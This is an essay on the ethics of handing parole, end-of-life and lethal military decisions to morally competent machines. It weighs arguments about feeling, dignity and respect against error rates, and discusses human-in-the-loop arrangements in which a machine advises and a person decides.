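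A parole judge, unlike a machine, is subject to the law she applies. But a respectable judge in her sixties is unlikely ever to face a parole board, so she can do little more than imagine being in the prisoner's place. Imagining this may improve her decisions, but that is no reason to prefer her here, because we are assuming that the machine's decisions are already as good.

A prisoner also wants the judge to answer to him, so that if she refuses him parole, he can ask her why and tell her that she is wrong. The machine Semler imagines could answer to him better than present systems can, because it would be responsible for its decision and would change it if he gave a good reason. But he could never make it feel that it had wronged him. A prisoner who has just lost a year to a mistake may want someone to be sorry, but he probably wants a new hearing more.

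Mercy seems to need feeling more than fairness does. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised a difficulty about mercy in the courts. A judge who shortens a sentence is only being just if the offender's illness or terrible childhood makes the shorter sentence fitting. But if she shortens a fitting sentence out of pity, she gives away something that isn't hers. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up his own money, but the public appointed the judge to do justice.

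A machine that responds to moral reasons could make the allowances that justice requires, and if Murphy is right, a judge should not make any others. The most promising place for mercy is where several sentences would be just. If any sentence from four to six years is just, a judge who is moved by the offender can choose four without being unjust to anyone.

A machine could also choose four years, but the offender might value knowing that his story had moved somebody. Pity is uneven, though. Another offender with an equally sad story may tell it badly and get six years. In his place, I would not call that difference mercy, and a board that cares about equal treatment has reason to limit it, whether a person or a machine decides.

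### Decisions at the end of life

Semler thinks a patient who sees a doctor once, for a screening, doesn't need a doctor with feelings. But during a long illness, a patient might want a doctor who feels how serious things are, even if the medical advice would be the same. Semler allows that this may depend on the patient, since some people value a relationship with their doctor more than others.

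Most families probably want a person with them when they learn that a relative is dying. In 2019 a hospital in Fremont, California, sent a wheeled robot with a video screen to the bedside of Ernest Quintana, 78. A doctor on the screen told him that the hospital could not save him. His family complained publicly that a person should have come to the room. The doctor who made the judgment and delivered the news was a human being with feelings, and may well have been sorry to do it, but that was not enough for the family.

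The family's need for company is therefore partly separate from the question of who decides. A machine might estimate a man's chance of leaving intensive care more accurately than his doctors can. If the estimate is wrong, he may lose months of life, or spend his last weeks in pain for nothing. A nurse who has looked after him can sit with his wife and be moved by her grief, whoever made the estimate. If his wife has to decide whether to stop treatment, the decision is hers, just as Adam's decision was his own, and she needs the most accurate facts she can get.

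The question is harder when the hospital itself has to choose, for example between two patients who need the last bed. The family of the patient who doesn't get it might want the choice to have hurt whoever made it. But a doctor who has made a dozen such choices that week may feel numb, and it would be odd to say that her exhaustion wrongs the family. The hospital more plausibly owes them someone who will face them, explain the decision and take their loss seriously.

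Feeling also burdens the people who decide. Semler discusses John Danaher's suggestion that people might hand over tragic choices to machines. In these choices, every option leaves some moral claim unmet, so choosing can leave a moral stain on the person who does it. Semler accepts this suggestion only in rare cases, since making difficult decisions is part of how people develop as moral agents.

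### Killing in war

Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who think that programming a robot to kill treats a rational being as "merely an object".

Sparrow makes a related argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He begins with Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person intentionally must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who shoots an enemy fighter and spares a farmer responds to something about each of them. Sparrow says that when a robot selects the target, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

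Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launched it is the killer, and he may have the right relation to his victims. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometers away doesn't know whom he will kill either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. People dislike such weapons, but the usual understanding of just war does not rule them all out.

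Sparrow therefore gives convention a larger role. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill. He infers that people think killing by robot treats human beings like vermin, and he thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons.

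The dignity argument would change if the robot were a competent moral agent, because someone would then have made the decision and could have recognized the target as a person. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* describes respect as something moral agents owe each other, which seems to leave room for an artificial agent to show it. To exclude Semler's imagined machine, a defender of the dignity argument has to say that respect requires feeling.

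Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks the argument over autonomous weapons has always been about consciousness. A sophisticated weapon might do more to avoid killing than an exhausted soldier would, and might even sacrifice itself. Haiden infers that if critics still object, it must be because the weapon isn't conscious and cannot appreciate a life as a conscious being can. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* says that opponents have struggled to agree on any feature that all these weapons share and always violates dignity. Lack of consciousness is at least a clear candidate for such a feature.

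It is not obvious why a machine's lack of feeling should matter to its victim. One suggestion is that a victim cannot plead with a machine. Haiden replies that a machine could reliably stop shooting at anyone who surrendered, whereas human captors sometimes torture their prisoners. Another suggestion is that sending such a machine signals disrespect. Haiden compares this to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist has some grounds for complaint, but might not mind if the critic is well read and the review helps his career. Haiden concludes that people first need to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings.

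A civilian whom an army is about to kill by mistake surely cares more about the mistake than about who made it. In a reply to *Robots and Respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that if an army may permissibly send soldiers, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. A year earlier, they argued against such weapons on other grounds.

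Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that we may wrong people in ways they don't mind or never discover, as in Haiden's example of someone whose partner is secretly unfaithful. They are right about that, but a civilian who would have lived if the army had sent the robot has a much more serious complaint than one killed by a robot that felt nothing.

Sparrow considers a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. (People pilot these drones remotely, but the same argument could apply to autonomous ones.) He replies that civilians who choose between two threats have not really consented to either. Their preference therefore does not justify the attack, but it is still good evidence of what matters to them, and an army that is going to attack anyway should take it into account.

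Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a reason for human control that does not depend on feeling. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never require it, so a soldier can hold his fire out of pity, as Orwell did, or on a whim. Weapons that attacked every lawful target would remove this freedom and might kill far more people than soldiers would. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would be weaker if machines sometimes held back too. A true moral agent presumably could hold back, though they suspect that a machine's restraint is still scripted if it comes from a program.

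### The price in mistakes

Suppose judges get 10% of parole cases wrong and the machine gets 7% wrong. In 1,000 cases, keeping the judges means 30 more wrong decisions. Some of these keep harmless people in prison, and others release people who go on to hurt someone.

Let *h* be the human error rate, *m* the machine's error rate, *L* the average harm of an error, and *V* the value of having a person decide. Keeping the person is worthwhile if *V* is greater than (*h* − *m*) × *L*, which means the gap in error rates must be smaller than *V*/*L*. If having a person decide is worth a fiftieth of the harm of an average error, the threshold is 2 percentage points. The board in this example should use the machine because its gap is larger than that.

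When an error kills an innocent person, *L* is one life, so a gap of 10 points is justified only if having a person decide is worth a tenth of a life every time. Semler and Sparrow might say that a human decision also matters more when lives are at stake, but I doubt many people would accept that gap if the life might be theirs.

In parole, the benefits and risks of using a human judge also fall on different people. A prisoner may accept a higher risk of being wrongly refused because he wants a human judge, but he can't accept a higher risk of assault on behalf of a stranger who won't be at the hearing.

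Someone who cares only about harm should switch to the machine as soon as it does even slightly less harm than people. Jenkins and Purves come close to this view on civilian deaths, and their earlier objection to autonomous weapons could also be outweighed by a large enough moral improvement. Shany and Shereshevsky similarly accept that their objection might be outweighed if machines "dramatically out-perform" people and considerably reduce suffering. None of them gives a number for how much better machines must be, so two people could accept the same argument and disagree about whether a gap of 5 points is enough.

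Sparrow rejects judging machines by comparing their error rates with those of human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers usually kill three. Sparrow suggests that the proper standard is perfection, which we can reasonably demand of people even though they seldom achieve it. By this standard, a machine's own error rate must be so low that nobody should expect it to kill civilians unlawfully, however much better it performs than human soldiers.

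He is right about the soldier's excuse. But a general choosing between soldiers and machines is in a different position, because he can predict that the soldiers will fall short of the standard, and a third civilian will die if he sends them.

Sparrow's argument about respect could also change with public attitudes. If killing by robot is disrespectful partly by convention, it may stop being disrespectful when attitudes change, and error rates can affect attitudes. In Bigman and Gray's study of a child's operation, most participants preferred the computer when its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the doctor's, so their tipping point was below that. People may demand a larger gap before they let a machine kill, but if they have a tipping point there too, a sufficiently accurate weapon could eventually undermine the convention.

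### Advice from a machine, decision by a person

A common compromise is to let the machine advise and a person decide. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, but not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also had to give independent reasons for the sentence. It is hard to check that these reasons are independent, because a judge who has seen a high score may find them more convincing than she otherwise would.

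Leaving the final decision to a human can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a machine would get 7 out of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, and a judge working alone would get 10 wrong. If she overrules the machine in 10 cases, correcting 4 of its mistakes but reversing 6 of its good decisions, 9 decisions will be wrong. That is fewer than if she had worked alone, but more than if the machine had decided every case. Her overruling improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she disagrees with the machine.

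If a person never overrules the machine, the decisions are as accurate as the machine's, but she may be responsible in name only. Shany and Shereshevsky describe the worry that people defer so much to a machine's recommendations that human control of military systems becomes nominal. They still think that, at least for dignity, there is an important difference between a weapon that decides and a system that advises. A person who receives advice can refuse to fire, but this freedom means little if she has ten seconds and no information except the recommendation. She can still be blamed afterwards, but the family of the person she killed would be wrong to think that she had considered him.

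A board could instead let the machine decide ordinary cases and refer difficult ones to a judge. Sparrow objects to a similar plan for weapons because recognizing that a moral question is difficult takes the same kind of judgment as answering it. A machine that overlooks a threat to a prisoner's life will not refer his case. Sparrow's objection seems right for facts the machine misses altogether, but a junior doctor often knows that a patient needs a specialist without knowing what is wrong. The board could also have judges review a random sample of the cases the machine did not refer.

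Another division would let the machine approve releases but leave every refusal to a judge. Prisoners facing refusal, who have the most to lose, would then have a person to argue with. Victims' families might reasonably object that they also want a person to answer to them, especially after a serious crime, so the board might leave releases in such cases to judges too.

Semler suggests that people can sometimes give up their claim to a human decision, for example when an employee would prefer to have an AI decide whether to fire her. A prisoner who distrusts the local judges could similarly ask for a machine to decide. He would give up only his own claim, and the board would still have to protect everyone else.

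However the board divides the decisions, it can check whether its judges are really deciding. It could occasionally give them an invented file with a plainly bad recommendation and count how many sign it.
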